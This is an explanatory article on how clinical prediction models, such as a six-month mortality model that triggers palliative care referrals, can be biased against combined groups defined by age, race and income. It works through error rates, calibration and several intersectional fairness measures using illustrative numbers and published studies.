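# Combined effects of old age, race and socioeconomic status on bias in clinical prediction models

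## What does combined bias by age, race and socioeconomic status mean in a clinical prediction model?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that turns a patient's data into a probability. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that the patient has a disease now, and prognostic models estimate the chance of a later outcome, such as death or a return to hospital. These models range from statistical formulas with a few inputs to machine learning systems with hundreds (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026, *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*). Clinicians and hospitals use the probabilities to decide who gets a test, a drug or a visit from a specialist team, so patients can miss out on care if the estimates for their group are wrong.

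Combined bias is the possibility that a model's errors are worse, or of a different kind, for people who belong to several of these groups at once. A model might predict fairly well for old patients, Black patients and patients on low incomes as separate groups, but poorly for old Black patients on low incomes. Researchers call such a combined group an intersectional subgroup. They have mostly studied two attributes at a time, often race and sex, so there is little evidence on age, race and socioeconomic status together.

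### A model that predicts death within six months

Suppose a hospital wants to bring palliative care to more of the people who need it. Palliative care aims to relieve symptoms and to fit treatment to what a seriously ill patient wants. Avati, Jung and colleagues (2018) explain in *Improving palliative care with deep learning* that doctors tend to overestimate how long their patients will live and that palliative staff are in short supply. The hospital therefore installs a model that uses each new patient's electronic record to estimate their risk of death within six months. The model flags patients whose risk is at or above a chosen threshold, and the flag prompts the offer of a palliative care consultation. In *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk*, Teeple, Chivers and colleagues (2023) examined a real model of this sort at three urban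 hospitals, but the counts below are made-up round numbers.

The hospital's 30% threshold implies a judgement about how many wasted consultations it will accept for each useful one. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) show in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the odds at the threshold give this ratio. At 30% the odds are 30 to 70, so the hospital accepts up to seven consultations with people who will survive the six months for every three with people who will not. They argue that the threshold should come from medical reasoning about these consequences, never from a search for the cut-off with the best-looking statistic.

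Out of 1,000 patients, 100 die within six months.

| | Died within six months | Alive at six months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (predicted risk 30% or more) | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model did not flag, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model did flag, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. The FPR is easy to confuse with the share of flagged patients who do not have the outcome, which is 90 out of 150, or 60%.

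Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Van Calster and colleagues give counts for ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a threshold of 10%, it missed 20 of 434 cancers (an FNR below 5%) but flagged 164 of 460 benign tumours (an FPR of 36%).

In the palliative case, a false negative is someone who dies within six months without being offered a consultation, unless a doctor happens to think of it. That is the usual outcome, since most people who need palliative care never receive it, according to *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI tools in end-of-life care. A false positive does less harm. *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, an evaluation of a similar model for cancer patients, judges harm unlikely because the flag leads to "merely a conversation" about the patient's goals. This seems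 right but incomplete, because a conversation about dying can distress someone who is not dying, and when there are few staff, each conversation takes a slot that another patient could have had.

Death is also only a proxy for need, which is what the hospital cares about. In the 2017 preprint of the Avati paper, *Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning*, a palliative care team read the charts of 50 randomly chosen patients with very high scores and found all of them suitable for referral, including those who lived for more than a year. So some false positives for death were still patients who needed palliative care. But about nine in ten patients in the score range the team sampled died within the prediction window, so the result tells us little about patients who score just above 30%. Using death as the outcome also hides missed need, because a patient who suffers badly for two years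 but survives the six months is never counted as a miss in the table.

Unlike FNR and FPR, the AUROC, also called the c-statistic, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a patient without it, and guessing would give 0.5. For example, suppose that two of five patients died, with scores of 50% and 20%, and three lived, with scores of 35%, 10% and 5%. There are six possible pairs of one patient who died and one who lived. The patient who died has the higher score in every pair except the one with scores of 20% and 35%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. For the whole hospital, the same calculation uses 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs.

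The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a serious fault can leave it unchanged. If all five scores were divided by ten, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but no patient would reach the threshold for a consultation. If a model lowered the scores of only one group of patients in this way, the AUROC within that group would also stay the same.

The fault shows up in calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and the rate at which the outcome occurs. Among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% should die. The simplest check divides the observed number of deaths by the expected number, which is the sum of the predicted risks. In the hospital, the predicted risks of all 1,000 patients sum to 100, and 100 died, so the ratio is 1. For the 200 patients who live in the poorest neighbourhoods, the predicted risks sum to 16, but 24 died, a ratio of 1.5. If the shortfall is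 uniform, a patient from those neighbourhoods whose true risk is 36% gets a score of 24% and is not flagged. The other 800 patients had 84 expected deaths and 76 observed, so the two errors cancel in the hospital's total. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in the women Van Calster and colleagues studied, but 23% more cancers occurred than it predicted.

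### When a difference between groups is bias

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines bias broadly. Its page *Identifying and Measuring Artificial Intelligence (AI) Bias for Enhancing Health Equity* describes bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of people or groups in comparison to others, where treatment includes predictions as well as decisions. A clinical prediction model can make more mistakes about one group, or a hospital can use the model's scores to give that group fewer resources, and either can happen without the other. The usual test is whether a model performs about equally well across demographic groups, but according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, that test does not necessarily suit the allocation of resources. The standard example is an American program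 that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so an accurate forecast of spending could still pass over people who were ill.

If one group dies at twice the rate of another, a good model will flag more of its members, and that alone is not a sign of bias. Real differences in illness also produce unequal error rates, even in a model that estimates everyone's risk correctly.

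A model can assign every patient the correct risk and still have very different false negative rates (FNRs) in two groups. Suppose every patient has either a 40% or a 10% risk of death, and the model correctly identifies and flags those at 40%. In group A, which has 500 patients at each risk level, 200 flagged and 50 unflagged patients would die, so the FNR is 50 out of 250, or 20%. In group B, which has 100 high-risk and 900 low-risk patients, 40 flagged and 90 unflagged patients would die, so the FNR is 90 out of 130, or 69%.

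Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, prove a general version of this. When groups differ in their mix of patients, even the best possible model will usually perform better in some groups than in others, so neither equal nor unequal performance reliably shows whether a model is fair. They also show that if the data leave out some patients, or record their outcomes wrongly, a model can look accurate in every group and still be wrong about the patients it is used for. No one can detect this from the data without already knowing how patients were left out or outcomes misrecorded.

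Algorithmic bias means a systematic difference between groups in a model's errors, or in the care that follows from its scores, that real differences in illness do not explain. A raw gap in FNR is a reason to investigate further. The 90 people in group B still die without a consultation, and a hospital may well want to address that. Recalibrating a model that is already well calibrated would not help them, but a lower threshold or another way of identifying them might.

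Equal error rates do not guarantee equal results for patients, either. Anderson and colleagues studied UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of urinary tract infection in feverish children under two and recommends a catheter sample when the risk reaches 2%. In 2022 its developers replaced race with two clinical inputs. The share of infections the calculator caught became more equal between Black and other children. The expected value of the children's outcomes, calculated from the costs of each path through testing and treatment, hardly changed (0.9504 before, 0.9499 after). The difference in that value between the racial groups shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, but the researchers could not distinguish this change from chance. Their count of changed catheter decisions covers only 292 children, so the study is weak evidence that the gap in outcomes stayed the same. It is better evidence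 that measures of error rates and measures of outcomes can give different results.

### Race, old age and socioeconomic status

Race is a social category. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University of Pennsylvania who spent four years researching race in medical algorithms, said that "race is a bad variable" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn study on racial bias in health care algorithms* (2024). Her point is that race always stands in for something else, such as genetic ancestry or social and environmental factors, which she listed in an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute. She also said that including race in an algorithm sometimes reduces disparities, probably because it is the best available proxy for the effects of racism. Whether a model includes race therefore doesn't determine whether it is racially biased.

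A report may put everyone over 65 in one group, but the risk of death keeps rising with age within that group. *Predicting Patient Mortality for Earlier Palliative Care Identification in Medicare Advantage Plans* studied a model built only on Americans aged 65 and over, and age and gender were still the most influential inputs. A mortality model treats a 67-year-old and a 92-year-old very differently. Older people are also not always served worse than younger people. *Recognising dying*, a review of AI in end-of-life care, lists younger people among the groups who fare worse near death, for instance by dying in hospital, alongside people from Asian or Black ethnic groups and people living in deprivation.

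Socioeconomic status (SES) is a person's position in society, based on income, wealth, education, occupation or housing. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) lists several of these among the drivers of disease that many medical algorithms ignore. Hospitals rarely record these factors directly and instead use proxies, such as a patient's insurance or postcode.

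### Where the idea of intersection comes from

The argument for examining combinations of characteristics comes from employment law. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) examined how American courts had handled discrimination claims by Black women.

Her first case was *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a seniority-based layoff. Five Black women sued. The court found no past sex discrimination for the seniority rules to perpetuate, because General Motors had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim, suggesting that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company, and refused to let them combine the two grounds. Checking a model's errors by sex and by race, but not by both together, repeats the court's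 procedure.

The error in *Moore v Hughes Helicopter* was different. The plaintiff complained of discrimination as a Black woman, and the court would not let her use statistics on all women or all Black workers. She could use only figures on Black women, who held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory jobs. The numbers were so small that promoting just two Black women would have brought the group up to its expected share, and the court declined to find even a preliminary case of discrimination. People who audit models for small combined groups have much the same problem.

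Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a person can be hit from any direction or from several at once. She wrote that Black women sometimes face the same discrimination as white women, sometimes the same as Black men, often both together, and sometimes discrimination specific to them, "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". Her cases concern race and sex, but she also included class and age when she described a basement where the most disadvantaged people stand at the bottom with others on their shoulders.

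### Additive and super-additive effects

Studies of prediction models quantify part of this by comparing error rates between groups. Suppose a model's false negative rate (FNR) is 35% among white patients on higher incomes, 40% among Black patients on higher incomes and 42% among white patients on low incomes. The second and third groups' rates are 5 and 7 points above the first group's. The question is what FNR to expect among Black patients on low incomes.

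- Additive: 35 + 5 + 7 = 47%. The combined group's excess is the sum of the separate ones.
- Super-additive: 35 + 5 + 7 + 8 = 55%. The last 8 points belong to the combination and to neither attribute alone.

Even an additive result is bad for the people concerned, because their two excesses total 12 points, a larger gap than a comparison by race or by income alone would show. Crenshaw's "greater than the sum" corresponds to the super-additive case, although she was writing about kinds of treatment as much as amounts.

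Whether the combined bias is larger than expected depends partly on the scale. Adding the differences of 5 and 7 percentage points to 35% gives an expected 47%, while multiplying 35% by 40/35 and by 42/35 gives 48%. A group at 48% is therefore slightly above the additive expectation and exactly at the multiplicative one.

Old age adds a third term, which may be negative. Age raises a mortality score, so the hospital's model may well miss fewer of its old patients. If being old lowers the FNR by 6 points, the additive expectation for old Black patients on low incomes is 35 + 5 + 7 − 6 = 41%. Suppose the hospital finds 47% instead. That is 6 points above what the separate effects predict, so this group has not had the reduction in FNR that old age gives other patients. The excess is easy to miss because 47% is also the additive expectation for younger Black patients on low incomes.

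## Why can a model pass separate checks on age, race and income and still fail for a combination?

Suppose the hospital records its mortality model's results until 800 patients have died within six months. Each of the eight groups formed by age (older or younger), race (Black or white) and income (low or high) has 100 of these deaths. The table shows how many of each 100 the model failed to flag, which is also the group's false negative rate (FNR) in per cent.

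| | Low income | High income | Both incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Black patients | 40 | 20 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Older white patients | 20 | 40 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Younger Black patients | 20 | 40 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Younger white patients | 40 | 20 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| All patients | 120 of 400 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |

Older and younger patients each have 120 misses among 400 deaths, an FNR of 30%. The figures are the same for each race and each income group (bottom row). Checking two attributes at a time also gives an FNR of 30% for every group. The right-hand column shows this for age and race. For the pairs that include income, older patients on low incomes have 40 + 20 = 60 misses among 200 deaths, and so do Black patients on low incomes.

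Three attributes with two values each give 26 possible groups, of which six use one attribute, twelve use two and eight use all three. The false negative rate is exactly 30% in each of the first eighteen. It differs only among the last eight, where it is 40% for older Black patients on low incomes and 20% for older Black patients on high incomes. These differences cancel in the larger groups because changing any single attribute moves a patient from a 20% group to a 40% group or back, so pooling two groups that differ in one attribute always averages a 20% rate with a 40% rate.

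Exact cancelling is rare in real data because the numbers would have to balance on all eighteen checks, so partial cancelling is more plausible. *FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) tested a model that predicts whether people newly diagnosed with glaucoma will need surgery within six months. It covered combinations of race and gender, but not age or income. The largest racial gap in the false negative rate, the share of patients needing surgery whom the model missed, was 8 points, between Black and white patients. The gap between men and women was 17 points, but the largest gap between combined groups was 33 points. Among white patients, the model missed 55% of the men who needed surgery and 22% of the women. Among Black patients, the gender gap reversed, with the model missing 28% of the men and 34% of the women.

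That may still be noise, because the combined groups had only 130 to 247 test patients each, and fewer who needed surgery. Souligne and Subbian also randomly shuffled the group labels 200 times and compared error rates estimated from the patients' other characteristics. The disparities in the real data rarely exceeded those in the shuffled data by more than their tolerance of 10 points, so they concluded that the gaps were consistent with chance. But they warn that this test can miss real bias when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome.

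### When separate checks are enough

If the effects of the attributes simply add up, an auditor can work out the error rates for combined groups from the separate checks. In the earlier example, the FNR is 35% for white patients on higher incomes, being Black adds 5 percentage points and low income adds 7. With equal numbers of deaths in the four groups, the FNR is 43.5% for Black patients and 38.5% for white patients, a gap of 5 points, and the gap by income is 7 points. The auditor can therefore calculate the 47% FNR for Black patients on low incomes without measuring that group separately, which helps when the group is small.

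This is more complicated when the share of patients on low incomes differs by race. Suppose 80 of every 100 Black patients who die are on low incomes, compared with 20 of every 100 white patients. The FNRs by race are then 45.6% and 36.4%, a gap of 9.2 points, because the comparison by race now includes part of the effect of income. To recover the true gaps of 5 points for race and 7 for income, the auditor has to fit an additive model, a regression that estimates both effects together.

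In the eight-group example, an additive model explains none of the differences between groups. It estimates an effect of zero for every attribute and predicts an FNR of 30% for everyone. Older Black patients on low incomes have an FNR of 40%, which is 10 points above that prediction, but whether they are worse off than "the sum of the parts" depends on the baseline. Younger white patients on high incomes have an FNR of 20%, and changing any one attribute adds 20 points. Adding all three changes would give 80% for older Black patients on low incomes, well above their actual 40%. An audit that calls an effect super-additive therefore needs to state its baseline, and testing for such an effect requires data on the combined groups themselves.

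### Subgroup fairness and the size of the group

Kearns, Neel and colleagues call this problem fairness gerrymandering (*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, 2017). In their example, a classifier flags all Black men and white women and nobody else, in a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. It flags half of each sex and half of each race, but everyone in two of the combined groups and no one in the other two. They note that this can happen by accident as well as by design.

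The obvious remedy is to demand equal treatment for every possible group, but no imperfect model could meet that demand. After the fact, someone can always define a group as "the people the model got wrong", and the model will have failed all of them. Kearns and colleagues therefore require the auditor to settle beforehand which attributes and rules may define a group. Their definition, subgroup fairness, then sets a limit, γ (gamma), that applies to every group on the list:

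group's share of all patients × |share flagged in the group − share flagged overall| ≤ γ

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. For error rates the formula changes slightly. Kearns and colleagues write it out for false positives and note that false negatives work symmetrically:

share of all patients who are in the group and have the outcome × |FNR in the group − overall FNR| ≤ γ

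If the 800 deaths in the eight-group example occurred among 8,000 patients, each combined group's deaths make up 100/8,000 = 0.0125 of all patients. Each group's FNR differs from the overall 30% by 10 percentage points, so the weighted difference is 0.0125 × 0.10 = 0.00125. The model fails if γ is 0.001 and passes if γ is 0.002.

A model can easily pass while failing a small group, because the check multiplies the gap by the group's size. Suppose a model flags a group 30 percentage points less often than patients overall, and the group makes up 0.1% of patients. The weighted gap is 0.001 × 0.30 = 0.0003. Even a gap of 100 points would give only 0.001. The version for false negatives gives the group even less weight, because it counts only members who have the outcome. If one in ten members does, a 30-point gap in the false negative rate counts as 0.00003.

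Kearns and colleagues weight each group's gap by its size because nobody can estimate a rate accurately from a handful of people. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how auditors who apply one fixed cut-off to raw gaps raise false alarms in small combined groups and overlook real disparities in large ones. Some adjustment for size is therefore necessary, but this one gives the same verdict whether a small group's gap is unknown or known to be large, and those are very different situations for patients.

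Kearns and colleagues also prove that finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard in the worst case. This matters when there are very many possible groups, as in their test, which used 18 attributes. An auditor with three attributes can check all 26 groups, but the eight smallest are still hard to assess because they contain too few patients.

### Ratios and the worst-off group

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object to the weighting on ethical grounds, because the people who most need a fairness measure's protection often belong to small minorities. In their toy example, 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority receive a favourable decision. The table gives subgroup fairness for three sizes of minority, alongside the measure they propose instead.

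| Minority's share of the population | Weighted gap (subgroup fairness) | ε (differential fairness) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.175 | 2.08 |
| 10% | 0.063 | 2.08 |
| 1% | 0.007 | 2.08 |

Their measure, differential fairness, compares every pair of combined groups by dividing one group's rate by the other's:

e^(−ε) ≤ share of group i with a given result ÷ share of group j with that result ≤ e^ε

The condition has to hold for each result, flagged or not flagged, and ε (epsilon) is the smallest number for which it does. Equal rates give an ε of 0. In the toy example the largest ratio is 80 to 10, so ε is the natural logarithm of 8, or 2.08. Foulds and colleagues developed the measure from the 80% rule, a guideline in American employment law. Under that rule, there is evidence of adverse impact if a disadvantaged group's success rate is less than four fifths of the advantaged group's. A ratio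 of exactly 0.8 corresponds to an ε of 0.22.

A limit on the ratio of rates between combined groups also covers the larger groups they make up. The rate among Black patients, for example, is an average of the rates among the combined groups of Black patients, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them, and a ratio of two such averages cannot exceed the ratio of the extremes. But a limit on the larger groups does not cover the combined ones. Among the eight groups, the highest FNR divided by the lowest is 40/20 = 2, an ε of 0.69, while every comparison by one or two attributes gives an ε of 0.

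Differential fairness is hard to estimate for small groups. If the model happens to flag nobody in a group of ten patients, the ratio is zero and ε is infinite, unless the auditor smooths the estimate. The measure is also based on who receives a decision, regardless of whether they needed it. Foulds and colleagues defend this by arguing that differences in risk between groups often result from injustice, so a fair system should not simply reproduce them. This argument has force for income and race but works badly for old age, because a palliative care model that flagged 30-year-olds as often as 90-year-olds would be useless. They also offer a variant that allows for legitimate reasons to treat groups differently, but it requires someone to decide which reasons are legitimate.

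A simpler approach is to report the error rate of the group that fares worst:

worst-group FNR = the highest FNR in any combined group

The worst-group false negative rate (FNR), the highest share of deaths the model misses in any group, is 40% for the eight groups. This measure ranks models differently from any measure of equality. A model that misses 45% of deaths in every group is perfectly equal, but its worst-group FNR is 45%, so by this standard the hospital should prefer the unequal model, which misses a smaller share of deaths in every group. A hospital therefore cannot improve the figure by making the model worse for groups where it already does well. The drawback is that the highest of many uncertain estimates is often high by chance. If a group has only five deaths and the model misses three, that group may set the worst-group FNR at 60%.

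### Calibration in every group

Subgroup fairness and differential fairness, in the forms above, apply to decisions. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, work with the predicted probabilities. They call a model α-calibrated on a group if, leaving aside at most a share α (alpha) of its members, the following holds for every score v:

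|average true risk of the group's members with score v − v| ≤ α

A model is multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is α-calibrated on every one of them. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for each of 800 patients, 100 from each of the eight combinations of age, race and income. The true risk is 40% in four of these groups and 20% in the other four, arranged as in the table. With an α of 0.05, the model is calibrated on all eighteen groups defined by one or two attributes, because the average true risk in each is exactly 30%. It fails on the eight groups defined by all three attributes, where its predictions are off by 10 percentage points.

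Calibration on a large group does not guarantee accurate predictions for the people in it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a model that assigns everyone in a group the group's average risk. It is perfectly calibrated on the group as a whole but useless for members whose own risk is far from the average. In a hospital, the sickest low-income patients could get the same middling score as every other low-income patient.

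Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow any group, demographic or not, that a reasonably simple rule can pick out from the data, such as a combination of four characteristics, provided that it makes up at least a minimum share of the population. They also give an algorithm that enforces the condition. Their upper limit on the number of patients the algorithm needs rises only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups increases it little. Allowing smaller groups or requiring stricter accuracy increases it much more: halving the minimum share multiplies the limit by about 2.8, and halving the permitted error α multiplies it by about 45.

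Multicalibration suits clinical use well because doctors may apply different thresholds to the same score, and the score has to mean the same thing at each one. But it depends heavily on data quality, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state that their method does not deal with unfair data.

### When the prediction changes the outcome

A prediction often leads to treatment, and successful treatment prevents the predicted event. This distorts the ordinary false negative rate (FNR). For example, a model might flag patients at risk of severe illness so that a team can treat them early. Suppose that in each of two groups, 100 patients would become severely ill without early treatment. The model flags 60 and misses 40 in each group, so it performs equally well in both.

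In the first group, early treatment prevents half of the 60 flagged illnesses. The hospital's records then contain 70 severe illnesses, 40 of which the model missed, so its false negative rate (FNR) appears to be 57%. In the second group, treatment prevents only six of the flagged illnesses, so the records contain 94 and the FNR appears to be 43%. An auditor would conclude that the model serves the first group worse, although it missed 40 illnesses in each group and the FNRs differ only because treatment helped the first group more. The same distortion could also make a model with unequal FNRs look equal.

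Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, avoid this by defining the error rates in terms of what would have happened without treatment:

counterfactual FNR = P(not flagged | would have the outcome if untreated, in the combined group)

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. Wastvedt and colleagues estimate it from the untreated patients, giving more weight to those who resemble the treated ones. An untreated patient who had a 75% chance of treatment counts as 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 people. The method works only if the records contain everything relevant that influenced the decision to treat, and if every kind of patient had some chance of going untreated.

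Wastvedt and colleagues then summarise the differences between all pairs of combined groups by their average, maximum and variance. Eight groups make 28 pairs. If the rates in the eight-group example were counterfactual, 16 pairs would differ by 20 points and 12 would not differ, giving an average of 11.4 points and a maximum of 20. The same kind of average over single attributes would be 0. If only one group had an FNR of 40% and the other seven had 20%, the average would drop to 5 points while the maximum stayed at 20, so Wastvedt and colleagues recommend looking at both.

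Researchers applied the method to a COVID-19 model that a large health system in the American Midwest used when deciding whether to transfer patients to dedicated hospitals. They tested it on 3,519 adults in six groups, defined by two age bands (up to 54, and 55 or over) and three racial categories (white, Black and other). The analysis did not include income. The average and maximum measures both indicated unfairness beyond a tolerance of 10 points, but the variance measure did not. Most of the unfairness came from differences between older and younger patients, with some differences by race within each age band. There were too few data on younger Black patients to calculate a confidence interval for their counterfactual false negative rate.

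Wastvedt and colleagues add that measures like theirs are not an intersectional analysis in the original sense, which examines the power relationships that produce inequality. Error rates can show which groups are missing out on care, but finding out why requires further investigation.

### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

The COVID-19 result raises a problem for any comparison that includes age. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, an imperfect model cannot be calibrated in every group and also have equal error rates across groups.

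Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) sets out the arithmetic. It involves the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and p, the rate of the outcome in the group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the hospital from the previous section, 10% of patients die, 60 of the 150 flagged patients die (a PPV of 40%) and the FNR is 40%. The formula gives 0.111 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.10, which matches the false positive rate (FPR) of 10% in the hospital's table. Suppose a hospital equalises the PPV and the FNR, at 40% each, across groups with different death rates. Each group's FPR then depends only on its death rate.

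| Death rate in the group | FPR |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 10.0% |
| 12% | 12.3% |
| 30% | 38.6% |

If a model has the same PPV and FNR in two racial groups with death rates of 10% and 12%, their FPRs will differ slightly, and most hospitals could accept that. If it has the same PPV and FNR in younger and older patients with death rates of 2% and 30%, the FPR will be about 21 times as high among the older patients. Evening out the FPRs would then make the PPV or the FNR unequal. The conflict is most severe across ages because the risk of death, and of many other outcomes that hospitals predict, rises steeply with age. Chouldechova's own data came from criminal justice, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and even that difference was enough to cause a lasting controversy.

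*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a related proof that does not depend on a threshold. Let x be the average score of patients who survive and y the average score of patients who die, and suppose both are the same in every group. In a calibrated group, the average score must equal the death rate. This means that 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1 in a group with a 10% death rate, and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3 in a group with a 30% death rate. The only solution to both equations is x = 0 and y = 1, so the model would have to give every survivor a score of 0% and everyone who dies a score of 100%, which no clinical model comes close to doing.

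As the previous section showed, error rates can differ between groups even when a model is not biased. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting. If a forecaster correctly gives one city an 80% chance of rain every day and another city 20%, people in the first city will cancel picnics even on its few sunny days, because no one can tell in advance which days those will be.

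Error rates can also change without any change in the predictions. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this point about the FPR, whose denominator is everyone without the outcome. In the hospital, the model flagged 90 of 900 survivors. If the hospital also began scoring 900 patients who came in for minor procedures and were at almost no risk, the FPR would fall from 10% to about 5% without helping any of the 90. The paper also reports that in one pretrial dataset, predictions were about as good for Black defendants as for white defendants (AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.75), although the FPR was much higher for Black defendants.

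A hospital could set a separate threshold for each group to bring their error rates closer together. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a shared threshold of 50% produces a false negative rate of 28.2% in one group and 52.6% in another where the outcome is less common. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% reduces its false negative rate to 26.6% but raises its false positive rate from 9.3% to 26.9%, close to the first group's 26.7%. Two patients with the same 40% risk then get different decisions because they belong to different groups. Setting thresholds by race would be hard to defend, and setting them by age only somewhat easier.

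For a palliative care model, calibration within each combined group seems the better first requirement, since doctors act on the score itself. But even correct scores can leave most of one group's dying patients unflagged, as happened with group B in the previous section. The hospital also needs to know the FNR in each combined group and decide how high it can be before someone has to act.

### What the 2026 review of fairness measures concluded

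*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, The Lancet Digital Health, 2026) reviewed 42 papers and 63 fairness measures, only 19 of which were designed for health care. More than half of the measures (33) depend on a threshold, which researchers may have chosen without any clinical reason. Only one, subgroup net benefit, measures the clinical usefulness of the resulting decisions.

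The review advises against using differential fairness for now because there is too little evidence about how it behaves in practice. It also questions the four-fifths rule that inspired the measure, since the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to capture American law on disparate impact. The review also advises against equalised odds, a popular measure that combines the gaps in true and false positive rates into one number, because the result is hard to interpret. Wastvedt and colleagues started from equalised odds but report false negatives and false positives separately, which avoids that objection. The review excluded counterfactual measures, so it does not assess theirs.

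Matos and colleagues recommend comparing AUROCs between groups. This comparison alone would miss poor calibration, but they also recommend a separate calibration plot for each group, read together with a measure of how well the model ranks patients. They advise caution with worst-group recall, which is 100% minus the worst-group FNR, although it fits the ethical view that the worst-off group should come first.

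Matos and colleagues favour setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group over insisting on equality. They note that a 0.10 gap in AUROC may have quite different consequences for patients when it is between 0.90 and 0.80 than when it is between 0.70 and 0.60. A minimum also works better for age, because a hospital can require a tolerable FNR for both older and younger patients without expecting the two rates to match.

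The review mostly lists gaps in the research on combined groups. Most assessments still treat each attribute separately, and Matos and colleagues give the example of an 80-year-old Black woman whose disadvantages might be missed by separate checks on age, race and sex. Researchers seldom report confidence intervals for fairness measures, and hardly any work addresses how many patients an audit needs.

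## How are old age, race and socioeconomic status recorded, and who chooses the groups to check?

To measure the false negative rate (FNR) among older Black patients on low incomes, an auditor first has to identify those patients. Hospitals record age almost exactly, race less reliably and income hardly ever. A mistake in any of the three puts people in the wrong combined group.

### Age

Nearly every hospital record contains a date of birth, but auditors lose much of that precision when they group everyone aged 65 and over together. The table gives made-up results for 1,000 older patients scored by the hospital's palliative care model. The last column is the 95% confidence interval, the range of true false negative rates that fit the data reasonably well.

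| Age | Deaths missed (FNR) | Survivors flagged (FPR) | Interval for the FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–74 | 15 of 25 (60%) | 19 of 475 (4%) | 41–77% |
| 75–84 | 14 of 35 (40%) | 38 of 315 (12%) | 26–56% |
| 85 and over | 6 of 40 (15%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 7–29% |
| All 65 and over | 35 of 100 (35%) | 101 of 900 (11%) | 26–45% |

The bottom row doesn't show that the model misses most of the patients under 75 who die, or that it flags four in ten of the patients over 85 who survive. A single change to the threshold would help one group and harm the other.

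Finer age bands give less precise estimates. The interval for the youngest band is twice as wide as the one for the whole group, and the intervals get much wider when the bands are also split by race and income. If one in five of the patients who died was Black, the three bands contain 5, 7 and 8 Black patients who died, and splitting those by income leaves two to four in each group. An auditor can avoid bands by keeping age as a number and fitting a smooth curve to show how the false negative rate varies with it. This uses all 100 deaths, but it assumes that the rate changes gradually.

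The standard American method for removing identifying details from medical data requires researchers to put everyone over 89 into a single group, so no one can use such a dataset to compare 90-year-olds with 100-year-olds.

### Race

The race in a patient's record depends on who entered it. Patients' own answers are the usual standard, but staff at a busy admissions desk may guess from appearance or surname, or copy an old entry. People who arrive unconscious or with advanced dementia often cannot answer.

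Old age makes this worse in the United States. Medicare, the public insurance that covers nearly everyone from 65, has codes for several racial and ethnic groups. But when Lloren, Liu and colleagues (2019) used these records to compare hospital readmissions in *Measuring hospital‐specific disparities by dual eligibility and race to reduce health inequities*, they limited the racial comparison to white and Black patients because they judged the other codes too inaccurate. Part of the reason is that many of the codes come from Social Security applications, which before 1980 offered only white, Black and other, so an older Chinese American may still have a code from that list.

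Even accurate race codes are broad. "Black" covers both people whose families have been in the US for centuries and recent immigrants from Nigeria or Haiti. Researchers also define racial groups differently. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) cites a survey of 60 papers from a leading fairness conference that found 14 different racial schemes, none of which matched the US census. It also cites work in which small changes in definition doubled the measured disparity.

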